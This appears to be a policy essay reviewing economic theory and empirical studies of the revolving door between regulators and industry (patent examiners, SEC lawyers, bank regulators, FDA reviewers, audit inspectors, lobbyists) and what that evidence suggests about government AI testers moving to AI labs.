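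These benefits depend on the industry wanting some of the same skills that the government needs. A tester who learns to find faults in AI agents serves both. If labs mainly wanted people with good contacts, an ambitious tester would spend some of their testing time networking. Aggression is also a useful signal to labs only if it takes ability, as it does when a tester finds a fault that a lab's own staff missed. A harsh report alone is weak evidence of ability because anyone can write one.

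*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995) models a long-term relationship between regulators and the managers of utilities, such as electricity companies. Managers decide how much to invest, and regulators decide how to treat the company. A company cannot undo its investment once it has built a power station, so it will invest little if it expects the regulator to cut its prices afterwards. When managers and regulators serve fixed terms that end together, investment stays minimal. Staggered terms and later jobs in the industry for regulators can increase investment, provided each side responds to what the other did before.

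The cooperation Salant describes could help AISI get access to AI models. A lab takes a risk when it shares an unreleased model with AISI, and it may share more if it expects the testers to treat it fairly over many years. But Salant's result concerns the regulated firm's performance. An official who is careful to keep a lab's trust might also be slow to publish an embarrassing finding.

Other economists have focused on collusion. Brezis and Weiss (1997) treated a well-paid later job as an implicit bribe, which a firm offers if lax regulation is worth more to it than the job costs. They noted that an official's salary in office doesn't affect the choice between being strict and being lenient, because the official receives it either way. Higher public pay could still help by making an AI lab's offer less attractive, but only for officials who can keep their posts if they refuse it.

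An implicit bribe has an obvious weakness, which is that the firm gets the favour first and could then refuse to hire the official. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, showed how the promise can become credible without anyone making it aloud. In their model a firm repeatedly seeks approval for a new product. Approval is worth G to the firm, and an unsafe product causes damage D. The chance that the product is unsafe is q, and

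D > G > qD.

Under these conditions the government approves the product unless someone produces evidence against it. If G is 10, D is 40 and q is 0.1, the expected damage is 4, which is less than G, so approval is the sensible default. If the product is unsafe, approving it leaves society worse off by 30. The government employs an expert to look for evidence, but the expert can sometimes hide it. If the expert reports no evidence, the product may be safe, or the expert may have missed the fault or kept quiet about it.

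Each expert serves for one period, but the firm remains across many. Because hiring is public, later experts can see whether the firm rewarded earlier ones for finding nothing. A firm that cares about the future therefore has a reason to keep its unspoken promise to hire experts who find nothing, and it can always say it hired them for their skills. If the firm deals with the agency only once, or cares little about the future, experts have no reason to trust that promise, and the government can safely let them take industry jobs.

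The leading labs release new models often and only a few institutes test them, so labs and testers deal with each other often enough for such a promise to work. A lab would gain most from the silence of an official at the EU AI Office, which has legal powers. Courting a tester at AISI or CAISI could mainly help a lab avoid bad publicity or stricter action by someone else. De Chiara and Schwarz add that a government may sometimes prefer less capable experts, because a firm gains little by courting someone who would probably have missed the fault anyway.

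### Who chooses to become a regulator

The models so far start with an official already in the job. In *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, Bond and Glode (2014) asked who takes the job in the first place. In their model, workers choose between banking and regulation, and banks and regulatory agencies set the pay they offer. Highly skilled workers succeed more often in either job. Regulators also get a benefit that bankers do not, such as a sense of public service, and in the basic model it is worth the same to everyone.

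In the paper's numerical example, a highly skilled worker succeeds two times in three and a less skilled worker one time in three. Success is worth 300 to a bank, so banks pay the two workers 200 and 100 on average. Public service carries a benefit worth 50, after subtracting what a banker could expect to gain from misconduct, so an agency can hire the same workers for 150 and 50. The highly skilled worker costs the agency three times as much but finds only twice as many offences. A useful report therefore costs 225 if the highly skilled worker produces it and 150 if the less skilled one does, so the agency hires less skilled workers until none are left.

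Bond and Glode concluded that a larger budget would not close the skill gap, because the agency would mostly spend it on hiring more people of the same skill level. They considered this an efficient use of a fixed budget. The result reverses if bankers expect to gain more from misconduct than regulators gain from public service, because banking then offers the larger fixed benefit. The same reversal could happen in AI without any misconduct. If every researcher valued a lab's computing power at 50 more than public service, AISI would have to pay 250 and 150, and the highly skilled researcher would become the better value, though AISI could afford fewer people overall.

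A boom in the industry, such as the rise in AI companies' valuations, makes hiring more expensive for the agency. If success becomes worth 600 to a bank and the value of public service stays at 50, the pay needed to hire a less skilled worker rises from 50 to 150. An agency that hires only such workers on a fixed budget can then afford a third as many and gets a third as many reports. An agency that also employs highly skilled regulators loses them first. Bond and Glode predicted more misconduct during booms because fewer, less skilled regulators would have more bankers to watch.

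In a longer version of the model, young regulators gain skills on the job and can move to a bank in mid-career at some cost, and the more skilled gain more by moving. If highly skilled regulators would gain 60 and the others 30, only the highly skilled leave when moving costs 40. At a cost of 20 everyone leaves, and at 70 nobody does. An institute's turnover rate can therefore understate its loss, because the people who leave may be the best it has trained.

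The theory's weakest assumption, when applied to AI testing, is that two less skilled people can replace one highly skilled person. That may hold for checking routine documents, but it is much less plausible for finding a new way around a model's safeguards, which ten ordinary testers might never do. Bond and Glode acknowledged that their result needs some such substitution. Without it, an institute would have to pay the market rate for scarce talent or leave some tests undone.

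### When a good exit attracts better applicants

If officials can expect a well-paid job later, they may accept lower pay now. Bond and Glode warned that stopping regulators from moving to banks would make young regulators more expensive to hire. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (Incerti, 2025) describes later jobs as a form of deferred pay for Japanese civil servants. It also quotes the head of the British government's legal department, who was "all in favor of the so-called revolving door" because it helped her recruit.

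Economists who study migration have made a similar argument about the "brain drain" from poorer countries. If N people train for a profession and a share m of them emigrates, N(1 − m) remain. Emigration reduces the number who remain if N is fixed, but the chance of a job abroad may persuade more people to train. Suppose 100 people would train if nobody could leave. If a quarter of those who train now emigrate, the country keeps 100 when about 133 train and 120 when 160 train.

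Whether the country gains depends on its capacity to train. If foreign hospitals recruit its nurses and its nursing colleges have room to expand, the country may end up with more nurses than if nobody could leave, but if the colleges are full, it loses the nurses who go. Even if the number of nurses grows, some of the extra students might have done equally useful work in another profession.

The argument doesn't apply well to AISI, which has about a hundred technical posts. A nursing college may be able to add places, but AISI can't train more testers than its budget and headcount allow. Because the number of posts is fixed, having more applicants can't replace the people who leave for labs. It can only improve the quality of those hired, and only if AISI can tell which applicants are better. Hardly anyone would spend years on a doctorate for a chance at one of a hundred jobs, so the extra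 applicants add little to the national supply of testers.

The prospect of a later lab job also attracts people to government only if they need government experience to get that job. An established researcher whom Anthropic would already hire has no need to work for the UK government first. The prospect should therefore help most in recruiting promising junior staff, who need the most training and may leave soon after it starts to improve their work.

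### One official's choice

Suppose a tester has found a serious fault in a lab's new model and plans to leave after writing the report. She can document the fault thoroughly, which displays her expertise, or describe it so vaguely that nobody acts. She would want £20,000 to make up for the effort of being thorough, but the pride and her colleagues' respect that come with it are worth £30,000 to her. If she has no prospect of a lab job, she is £10,000 better off being thorough.

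Now suppose a job at the lab would be worth £200,000 more to her than her next best option. Her gain from being thorough becomes £10,000, plus £200,000 times the change thoroughness makes in her chance of getting the job.

| What the lab wants | What the lab can observe | Chance of a job if thorough | Chance of a job if lenient | Her gain from being thorough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | The quality of her work | 50% | 10% | £90,000 |
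| Skill | Nothing useful | 20% | 20% | £10,000 |
| Favours | What she left out | 10% | 50% | −£70,000 |
| Favours | Nothing useful | 20% | 20% | £10,000 |

The same job offer gives her a much stronger reason to do good work in the first case and a reason to hide the fault in the third. When the lab cannot observe her conduct, the job has no effect on it. So much money is at stake that if leniency raised her chance of getting the job by more than five percentage points, the expected gain would outweigh her other reasons for honesty.

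The lab whose model a tester evaluates can probably observe both her skill and her leniency, because it receives her findings and its own staff may already know of a fault she left out. A rival lab sees only what the institute publishes. It might well want her skills, but it would have no reason to reward her for sparing a competitor. A tester with several possible employers therefore has more to gain from showing expertise than one who wants to join a particular company.

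Different teams at a lab may want different things from the officials they hire. A safety team that needs people to find faults would not want someone known for missing them, whereas a government affairs team might value a friendly official. Even hiring for skill can distort officials' work, because a tester who wants to impress a lab may pursue a spectacular attack and neglect a dull but more dangerous fault.

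### Predictions that separate the two hypotheses

The third row of the table is the *quid pro quo hypothesis*, under which officials are lenient with firms that may later hire them. The first row is close to the *regulatory schooling hypothesis*, under which officials work harder or master complex rules because firms pay for that expertise. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared the two hypotheses in a 2014 study of American bank regulators and thought the data fitted the schooling hypothesis better.

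Their main test is whether more officials leave for industry when enforcement is strong or when it is weak. If the schooling explanation is right, more should leave when enforcement is strong, because knowledge of the rules is most valuable then. More people should also join the regulator at such times to learn the rules, as Cochrane (2014) noted in his account of the study. If officials are instead trading leniency for jobs, more should leave when enforcement is weak.

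Recessions provide a less decisive test. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports the researchers' argument that, if the quid pro quo explanation is right, fewer regulators should move to banks in a downturn. But banks hire fewer people of every kind then, so a fall in departures would also fit the schooling explanation.

Records of individual officials can distinguish the hypotheses more clearly. The quid pro quo hypothesis predicts that officials are softer on their future employer than on its competitors, especially in the months before leaving, and that lenient officials get the best jobs. The schooling hypothesis predicts no such favouritism. It predicts that the best jobs go to officials who handled the hardest cases, and that law firms and consultancies want to hire them too, not only the companies they regulated. If AISI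 released the relevant reports, an investigator could compare a departing tester's reports on the future employer's models with the same person's reports on rival models.

Schooling also predicts its own harm, because officials who profit from knowing complicated rules may prefer to write them. PBS reported the researchers' view that complexity, rather than laxity, draws regulators into banking. An AI official with this motive might favour an elaborate testing regime that few people outside government could understand, and later charge a lab to explain it.

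The EU AI Office can now enforce its rules, so it may provide a test of whether labs hire officials for their expertise or to reward leniency. A rise in lab hiring from the office would not answer this, since fines make both expertise and leniency more valuable. It would be more revealing to see whether the labs hired the officials who pressed the hardest cases or those who closed cases without asking for much.

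## Whether the prospect of an industry job changes how regulators act

Thousands of officials have left older regulatory agencies for the industries they oversaw, so researchers can compare how those people acted in office with where they went next. American patent examiners favoured the firms that later hired them. But lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who left for the firms that could most use their experience had been tougher than their colleagues. Officials' job prospects were not randomly assigned, so each result depends on how well the researchers chose their comparison.

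### Patent examiners favoured their future employers

Patent examiners decide whether an invention gets a patent and how much the patent covers. Most inventors apply through law firms, which hire many of the examiners who leave. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matched just over a million applications to the examiners who decided them between 2001 and 2015, then used official lists of patent practitioners to see which examiners had joined which firms.

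The July 2024 revision of the paper reports that examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate. An examiner who would otherwise grant about 67 of every 100 applications would grant roughly 76 to 79 of every 100 from a future employer.

The lower estimate compares the same examiner's decisions on different firms' applications, and adjusts for some firms doing better than others with every examiner. The patent office also assigns applications roughly at random among the examiners in each narrow specialism, so an examiner could not easily produce this result by choosing a favourite firm's best applications.

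There could still be an innocent explanation, because an examiner and a law firm might share a view of what deserves a patent. The examiner would then both grant the firm's applications and enjoy working there. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this by excluding the firm that hired the examiner and looking at other firms in the same ZIP code. People often choose where to live before they choose an employer, so the examiner might well have joined one of these firms instead. Examiners granted them 6.2 to 11 per cent more patents. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, the two economists called this somewhat stronger evidence, since a liking for one firm would not explain leniency towards others nearby.

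Examiners who later left the patent office also granted more patents to firms near their old colleges. They chose their colleges before joining the office, so their experience of the firms' applications could not have caused the preference. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern, which makes loyalty to a home region an unlikely explanation.

Examiners' extra leniency towards future employers was greater when the job market was stronger. It averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private job growth and 7.4 points in weak ones. Law firms hired about three times as many examiners in a good year such as 2005 as in a bad one such as 2009. This suggests that the chance of a job helps explain the leniency, since an examiner's opinion of a firm has no obvious reason to change with the economy.

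The additional patents were also worse. Patents that examiners granted to future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, and a patent that is cited often is probably more important. They were also broader. Examiners usually narrow a patent by making the firm add about 65 words to the shortest independent claim, one of the statements that define what the patent covers. They required 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words from future employers, although the data on claims contained errors that Tabakovic and Wollmann could not correct.

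Outside these favoured cases, the examiners who left seem to have done good work, since the patents they granted received about 6 to 9 per cent more citations than their colleagues'. They may have been better examiners who relaxed their standards only when a job was at stake.

The study's main weakness as a guide to policy is that it compares how examiners treated different firms, so it cannot show how hard they would have worked, or whether they would have taken the job at all, if they had been unable to leave for a law firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann found no evidence of explicit deals and did not think leniency required them, since an examiner might avoid annoying someone they were about to ask for a job.

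### SEC lawyers who joined specialist firms had been tougher

The SEC regulates American financial markets, and its trial lawyers take companies to court. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 of these lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By July 2011, 196 of them still worked at the SEC, 103 had joined private law firms, where they might defend clients against the SEC, and 37 had gone to other employers.

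The researchers judged toughness by how much money the SEC obtained, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. They did not count wins because 93 per cent of the cases settled, and a settlement can follow from either strong or weak pressure.

As a group, the lawyers who joined law firms differed little from the others. They obtained more money in cases where the SEC obtained any, but their cases were no more likely to involve criminal proceedings or a charge against the chief executive. The pattern was clearer when deHaan and colleagues counted how often each law firm had defended clients in the sample. Compared with a move to a typical destination, a move to one at the 75th percentile of this count was associated with 28 per cent higher damages in the lawyer's SEC cases, a 6.8 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings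 and a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

The researchers interpreted this as support for the human capital hypothesis, which holds that lawyers enforce the rules more aggressively to build and display expertise that employers value. Specialist firms had the most use for someone who knew how the SEC builds a hard case. However, the pattern could also arise if the best lawyers got both the biggest penalties and the best jobs without changing their behaviour. deHaan and colleagues controlled for law school, experience and each lawyer's estimated chance of leaving, and the pattern remained. They added that the explanation matters little to policy, since the SEC got the tough enforcement either way. The explanation does matter to whether job prospects *cause* tougher enforcement, which the study cannot settle.

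The study's largest gap is the investigations that the SEC dropped. Court records begin only after the agency has decided to sue, and it does not release data on dropped investigations. This matters because the greatest favour an official could do a company is to never bring the case. The researchers looked for indirect signs of such favours in scandals with heavy press coverage, which the SEC would have found hard to ignore. Lawyers who usually showed leniency by dropping cases might have sought lighter penalties in these ones instead. The researchers found no such effect, but this test is only a rough substitute for the missing data.

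The researchers did find some signs of leniency. Among lawyers who later joined specialist firms, those based in Washington were less likely to have cases that involved criminal proceedings. Damages were lower when the defence firms employed more former SEC lawyers. No lawyer in the sample joined a law firm they had faced in one of these cases, so the researchers could not test for the direct favouritism that appeared at the patent office.

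Robert Khuzami, a former head of SEC enforcement who joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, cited a study of SEC lawyers' careers as evidence that the revolving door does not weaken enforcement. POGO, a watchdog that investigates the US government, objected that this kind of statistical analysis may not be suited to studying the subtler effects. The gap in the court records supports the objection. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) also judged the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

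### Bank regulators left slightly more often when enforcement was strong

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied far more people but knew less about what each had done. They collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for an American banking regulator. They compared moves into and out of regulation with the number of severe orders each agency issued in each state, such as orders to stop a dangerous practice or to remove a bank's deposit insurance.

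Their estimates imply that when enforcement rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of usual variation, the yearly rate of entry into regulation rose by about 1.7 percentage points. The rate of exit to the private sector rose by about 0.3 points, from an average of 3.5 per cent. That fits the regulatory schooling hypothesis better than the quid pro quo hypothesis, under which exits should have fallen. The rise in exits was small, though, and most of the relationship between enforcement and staff movements came from new arrivals.

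Earlier work by the same three economists and Sumit Agarwal similarly found that more staff left for the private sector when state regulators had given banks harsher ratings.

The 2014 study's main weakness is that it has no data on individual decisions. An agency might issue a record number of orders while one of its examiners spared the bank he hoped to join, and its enforcement would still look tough in total. Lucca and colleagues called their own test "admittedly naïve" for reasons like this. They also relied on people who had posted their CVs on a networking site, which officials looking for a private job may be more likely to do.

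### Where drug reviewers went and what they approved

In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, doctors at Oregon Health & Science University, traced 55 people who had reviewed blood and cancer drugs at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2001 and 2010. According to Mezher (2016), in *FDA and the Public Interest*, 27 still worked at the FDA. Of the 26 who had left, 15 had worked or consulted for the drug industry. Bien and Prasad could not find the employers of eight reviewers, so the share of the 55 who went to industry was between 27 and 42 per cent.

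Prasad told The Scientist, in its *Q&A*, that the hope of an industry job might make a reviewer more likely "to want to be agreeable". That worry is reasonable, but counting where reviewers went cannot test it. Bien and Prasad would have counted the same 15 even if those reviewers had been the strictest in the agency. Drug companies also need people who can judge a cancer trial, and would presumably hire some reviewers regardless of what they had decided at the FDA. A later article, *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, nevertheless cited the count in arguing that hopes of future employment create bias among FDA staff.

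To detect bias, a researcher needs to compare the decisions of regulators who left for industry with those of colleagues who stayed. *The FDA Revolving Door* (Yang, 2023) makes this comparison for 724 reviewers and 1,121 drug applications between 2009 and 2019. During that time, 142 of the reviewers left for drug companies that had submitted applications.

The FDA was no more likely to approve a drug directly when a future leaver was on the review team. But once on sale, drugs reviewed by senior leavers drew more reports of harmful side effects than drugs reviewed by senior colleagues who stayed. Junior leavers did not show this pattern, but their reviews took longer, which Yang interpreted as extra effort to impress employers. Among all leavers, reviews took longer and drugs drew more reports of side effects when the applicant was close to the company that first hired the reviewer.

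These results are harder to interpret than those for patents. The average application had between six and seven reviewers in the data, and it is impossible to tell from a drug's side effects which of them missed a problem. Reports of side effects also depend on how many people take the drug, and a review may be long because the evidence was difficult. Only 32 of the 7,352 reviewer-application pairings involved a company that later hired the reviewer, too few to test convincingly for favouritism towards actual employers.

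Robin Forrest and colleagues found a similar problem when they reviewed 15 studies of what influences FDA decisions besides clinical evidence. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors*, reports that two-thirds of the studies used the speed of approval to judge the quality of decisions. Forrest's team thought the evidence was thin and mixed probably because informal influence is hard to measure, not because it is absent.

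### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how one examiner treated different firms, whereas deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers with one another. An official who is tough on nearly everyone but easy on one future employer would look lenient in the first kind of study and tough in the second. The patent examiners who left may have behaved this way, since the other patents they granted were of above-average quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann mention similar behaviour among some credit-rating analysts, who gave slightly higher ratings to companies they later joined but were more accurate overall.

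An average over a regulator's whole career can also hide favours done near its end. A 1986 study, cited by Lucca and colleagues, found that members of the US Federal Communications Commission who later worked in the industry voted for its interests more often in their final year. At the SEC, departing lawyers were less likely to charge a chief executive in their last year, but the difference disappeared when deHaan and colleagues compared the same lawyers' earlier and later cases. Only 15 lawyers had cases in both periods, so this comparison could easily have missed a real change.

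Patent examiners also have more chances than SEC lawyers to please a future employer. Each patent helps one identifiable law firm, which can tell its client that it succeeded. Some of the firms that hired examiners filed more than 10,000 applications during the study, which gave examiners many small chances to please them. Most SEC lawyers appeared in only one case in the sample, against a law firm they did not later join. A firm that wants to hire an SEC lawyer gains nothing from the lawyer's past leniency towards another firm's client.

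Toughness is also more visible at the SEC than at the patent office. Court records name the SEC's lawyers, and any law firm can read what charges they brought and how much money they obtained. A patent examiner's refusal is noticed mainly by the firm that receives it, and that firm is unlikely to welcome it.

The number of possible employers seems to matter less than whether those employers benefit from leniency. Patent examiners could choose among many law firms, so they should have depended less on any one. They still favoured firms near their eventual workplace, because each firm had its own applications for them to approve.

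The table compares these conditions with those at AISI.

| Body | Who makes the decision | Who gains from leniency | Who can see toughness | Likely employers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US patent office | One examiner, with light supervision | The law firm that applied, and its client | Mainly that firm | Many law firms | More and weaker patents for future employers |
| SEC | A small team of lawyers | The company in court, and its lawyers | Anyone who reads court records | Many law firms | Tougher cases before a move to a specialist firm, with some signs of leniency |
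| US banking regulators | Varies by agency | The bank | The public, for formal orders | Many banks | Slightly more exits when enforcement is strong |
| FDA | A team of reviewers | The drug company that applied | Mainly that company | Many drug companies | No change in approvals, but more side effects for drugs that senior leavers reviewed |
| AISI | A team of testers | The lab that made the model | The lab, and others if AISI publishes | A handful of labs | No known measurement |

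### What carries over to AI testing

AISI's testers are in one respect in a more awkward position than any of these officials, because a lab that gains from a lenient evaluation might also hire the tester, and there are few other labs to choose from. At the FDA, only about 2 per cent of the reviews by people who later left for industry involved their own future employer. If a tester divided their time equally among five labs and then joined one of them, the figure would be 20 per cent.

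Higher industry pay and a strong job market also make leniency more likely. After two years, a patent examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a starting patent attorney can earn up to $160,000. The pay gap between AISI and the labs is proportionally at least as wide, even before counting shares. Patent examiners were about twice as lenient in strong job markets as in weak ones. If AI testers respond the same way, the risk is greatest during a hiring boom like the current one.

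On the other hand, AISI staff can do less for a future employer than patent examiners can. A patent is a legal right that can be worth a great deal, whereas a mild AISI report gives a lab no legal permission. Such a report would matter more if AISI supplied evidence to a regulator that could prohibit a release, as a House of Commons committee has proposed. Staff at the EU AI Office can already do more for a lab, and the most valuable favour there, as at the SEC, could be a decision not to open a case.

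Teamwork offers AISI some protection. A patent examiner can be lenient because supervisors have little time to check the work. At AISI, a tester who wanted to hide a fault would need colleagues to miss it or keep quiet. Many AI tests also run as software, so a colleague can repeat them to check the result. But the protection is weaker if everyone on the team hopes to work for the same few labs. If Yang's results are a guide, the concern is senior staff, who at AISI might decide which tests to run and how to word the conclusions.

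Leniency would probably be hardest to notice in the choice of tests. Suppose an attack on a model's safeguards would succeed after three days, but the tester gives up after two. The tester can truthfully report that the attack failed, without hiding any result, and the files may not show that another day would have changed the outcome. A researcher who studied only AISI's finished reports would miss this, just as deHaan and colleagues could not observe cases the SEC never brought.

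Two testers from AISI went on to join a safety team at OpenAI. Testers who hope to make a similar move have a reason to be thorough, much as SEC lawyers did when they hoped to join specialist firms. That reason is stronger if AISI publishes its findings and names the people who made them, as court records name the SEC's lawyers.

The SEC evidence therefore applies better to a tester who publishes under their own name and wants to join a safety team. The patent evidence applies better when one person makes decisions that only the lab will see, especially if that person hopes to work there. An institute could reduce the danger without stopping anyone from leaving by having a second person approve the choice of tests and by keeping staff off evaluations of a lab once they start discussing a job with it.

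None of these studies covers a government AI body, and nobody appears to have published a similar measurement for AISI, its American counterpart or the EU AI Office. Such a measurement would be very difficult today because there is so little data. Suppose testers found a serious fault in 50 per cent of their tests of other labs' models but in only 40 per cent of their tests of a future employer's, a gap about as large as the one at the patent office. A researcher would need around 390 independent tests of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap. Only two moves from AISI's technical staff to a lab are known, so there are unlikely to be that many tests of future employers' models.

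AISI could at least keep the records that a later study would need. If it assigned testers to labs at random where their skills allowed, a researcher could rule out that testers had chosen to work on models from labs they already admired, much as the random allocation of patent applications ruled out a similar choice by examiners. AISI could also record which tests a team considered but decided not to run, information of a kind missing from the SEC's court files.

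## What firms gain and change when they hire former regulators

American financial firms became less risky after they hired people from the agencies that supervised them, and large audit firms did better in inspections after they hired former inspectors. But in Washington, lobbyists lost about a quarter of their revenue when a senator they had worked for left office, so some former officials are valuable mainly for the people they know. Nobody appears to have done a similar study of AI companies. The evidence about former officials inside frontier labs comes from job titles, advertisements and personal accounts.

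A lab that hires a tester from AISI may want the tester's technical skill, knowledge of what government evaluators look for, or access to former colleagues, who will answer the tester's call sooner than a stranger's. The *alumni effect*, the good or harm that former officials do in later jobs because of their time in government, depends largely on which of these the lab uses. The public is better protected if the tester improves the lab's safeguards, but quicker answers from officials may help only the lab.

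### Audit firms improved their inspection results, and perhaps their audits

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies' accounts. Its inspectors examine some of each large firm's audits and report the deficiencies they find. Like AISI's testers, they see the work of several competing firms and have skills that those firms want.

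Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera (2022) found in *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB* that firms hired more former PCAOB staff after bad inspections and had fewer deficiencies afterwards. An early version of the study covered 2,361 inspections and 104 people who had moved from inspection work to senior jobs at the 11 largest audit firms, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires*. A firm with about 16 deficiencies in an inspection, rather than nine, hired roughly one more former inspector over the next 18 months, a large difference given that firms typically hired only one in that time.

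The improvement usually came the year after the hire. Hendricks and colleagues inferred from this that the recruits had retrained their new colleagues, since confidential information about coming inspections would have helped at once. They found no improvement when audit firms hired people from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting rules but does not inspect audits. This suggests that the firms gained from knowledge of inspections rather than from general accounting expertise. The comparison has a weakness, because a firm that has just had an unusually bad inspection will tend to do better next time whoever it hires, and firms did not turn to the standards board after bad inspections.

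The public gains only if audits become more reliable, and research conflicts on whether they do. Hendricks and colleagues found no significant link between the number of PCAOB hires and audit quality. They concluded that former inspectors know how to perform and document an audit in a way that satisfies the PCAOB, which does not necessarily make clients' accounts more accurate. Krishnan, Krishnan and Maex (2024), in *Does audit firm hiring of former PCAOB personnel improve audit quality?*, found that clients of firms with more PCAOB expertise had to correct their published accounts less often. Among clients at high risk of misstating their accounts, reported profits also depended less on managers' discretion, and auditors judged the clients' internal controls more accurately.

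An effect concentrated among risky clients might not show up in an average across all clients. That cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Krishnan and colleagues found fewer corrections among clients in general. Neither study can show how much the firms would have improved without hiring an inspector, since a firm with a bad report already has good reason to retrain its staff and spend more on audits.

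Practitioners told Krishnan's team that many audit partners spend their whole career at one firm and know only its methods, whereas a former inspector has seen several firms' methods and learned which ones work (George Mason University, *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?*, 2024). A tester who has examined models from several labs may have the same advantage.

KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, used recruits from the PCAOB to cheat on the regulator's inspections. In 2014 the PCAOB found deficiencies in 46 per cent of the KPMG audits it inspected. Three partners then tried to improve the results, partly by recruiting PCAOB employees who could help them get lists of the audits due for inspection, according to the law firm Debevoise (2019). KPMG staff revised the paperwork for some audits after the firm had issued its audit reports. The firm admitted this and agreed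 to pay $50 million in a settlement that also covered cheating in staff training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Such a scheme could improve a firm's inspection results without making its audits more reliable.

Inspection results can also improve for reasons unrelated to hiring. The four largest audit firms' deficiencies fell sharply between 2024 and 2025, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) put the odds that this was chance at 1 in 14,000. The cause could have been better auditing, different inspection methods or a change in the regulator's attitude.

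### Financial firms became less risky

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, identified which executives at American financial firms between 2001 and 2015 had worked for a financial regulator. In the quarter after a firm hired someone from its own regulator, firm-specific swings in its share price shrank by about 7.5 per cent of their average size. The firm also relied less on borrowed money. Firms with former regulators were more likely to have a chief risk officer and a board committee on risk.

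Shareholders and the public both seem to have gained. A firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6 per cent relative to its industry on the day it announced such a hire. A safer firm is also less likely to fail at the expense of its customers or the taxpayer. The shares may have risen because investors expected the recruit to win favours, but Shive and Forster found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. They could count only public enforcement actions, so they might have missed quiet favours.

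The recruits may not have caused the fall in risk. Risk did not fall when firms hired executives with no regulatory experience or executives from an agency that did not regulate them. Nor did it fall when a firm's existing chief executive gained regulatory experience by winning election to the board of a regional Federal Reserve bank. Shive and Forster concluded that firms hire from their regulators when they already see a need to become safer, perhaps because the regulator has asked them to.

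The speed of the change supports this view, since a new executive could hardly transform a bank in three months. The comparison with chief executives is less persuasive, because a seat on a Federal Reserve board teaches far less about supervision than years as an examiner. A firm that has decided to become safer also still needs someone who knows how, so the recruit could be useful even if they didn't prompt the decision. If labs behave in the same way, they would hire more people from AISI partly because they expected closer scrutiny, and a simple before-and-after comparison would give the recruits too much credit.

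### Lobbyists lost revenue when their senator left office

Officials acquire skills and contacts in the same job, so it is hard to tell which an employer is paying for. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by studying former congressional staff who became lobbyists. When a senator retires or loses an election, a lobbyist who used to work in that senator's office still knows as much about policy but has lost a contact in power.

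The study used lobbying firms' own reports from 1998 to 2008. For each lobbyist in each half-year, the economists estimated

log R = α + βP + γ + θX.

R is the revenue from all the contracts the lobbyist worked on, and P is the number of the lobbyist's former employers still in Congress. α is a constant for each lobbyist, which removes lasting differences in talent. γ removes changes over time that affected everyone connected to the same party and chamber, and X is the lobbyist's experience. With these controls, β measures the value of having a former employer in office.

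Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. For the median lobbyist, this was about $182,000 a year, although lobbyists shared this revenue with colleagues and their firm. Revenue did not decline before the senator left, dropped sharply in the following six months, and was still 20 per cent lower after three years. The loss was 36 per cent if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31 per cent if the senator had sat on the Appropriations Committee. Lobbyists whose senators sat on neither had no measurable loss.

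Changes already under way at the firms cannot explain this result, because the loss followed a politician's exit, not a hiring decision. The lobbyists and their firms clearly gained from the contacts. Their clients presumably expected something for their money, but the economists had no direct evidence that clients got the laws they wanted, and nothing in the study suggests that the public benefited.

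Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledged that former agency staff may depend less on contacts and more on expertise than these lobbyists did. This applies more to AISI's testers than to a political adviser such as Matt Clifford. But even Clifford was hired by Anthropic after a new prime minister had taken office, so the company presumably valued something more lasting than his relationship with the previous one.

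### Japanese companies received more government loans

Japanese civil servants usually retire at around 60 and move to another job, a practice known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". Incerti used official disclosures to trace the first job each retiree took between 2009 and 2019. Of roughly 12,400 moves, about half were to for-profit companies and half to non-profit or public bodies. The most senior officials were the most likely to join large publicly traded companies.

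Incerti matched companies that hired an official with similar companies that did not, and compared how their government loans changed. In the second and third years after the hire, the hiring companies held about 3 billion yen more in these loans, or roughly $30 million at the exchange rates of the time. The difference disappeared by the fifth year. Only officials from the finance ministry and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry brought an increase.

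Incerti also interviewed officials and executives, who thought former officials were valuable for their connections and often lacked technical or managerial expertise. Their answers make access the likelier explanation for the loans, but the figures would look the same if former officials had instead helped by writing good applications.

Non-profit organisations benefited too. When they had former officials as directors, the contracts they negotiated with ministries were worth about 50 million yen more. The first digits of these contracts' values also departed from the pattern accountants expect, which can be a sign that the two sides did not bargain hard.

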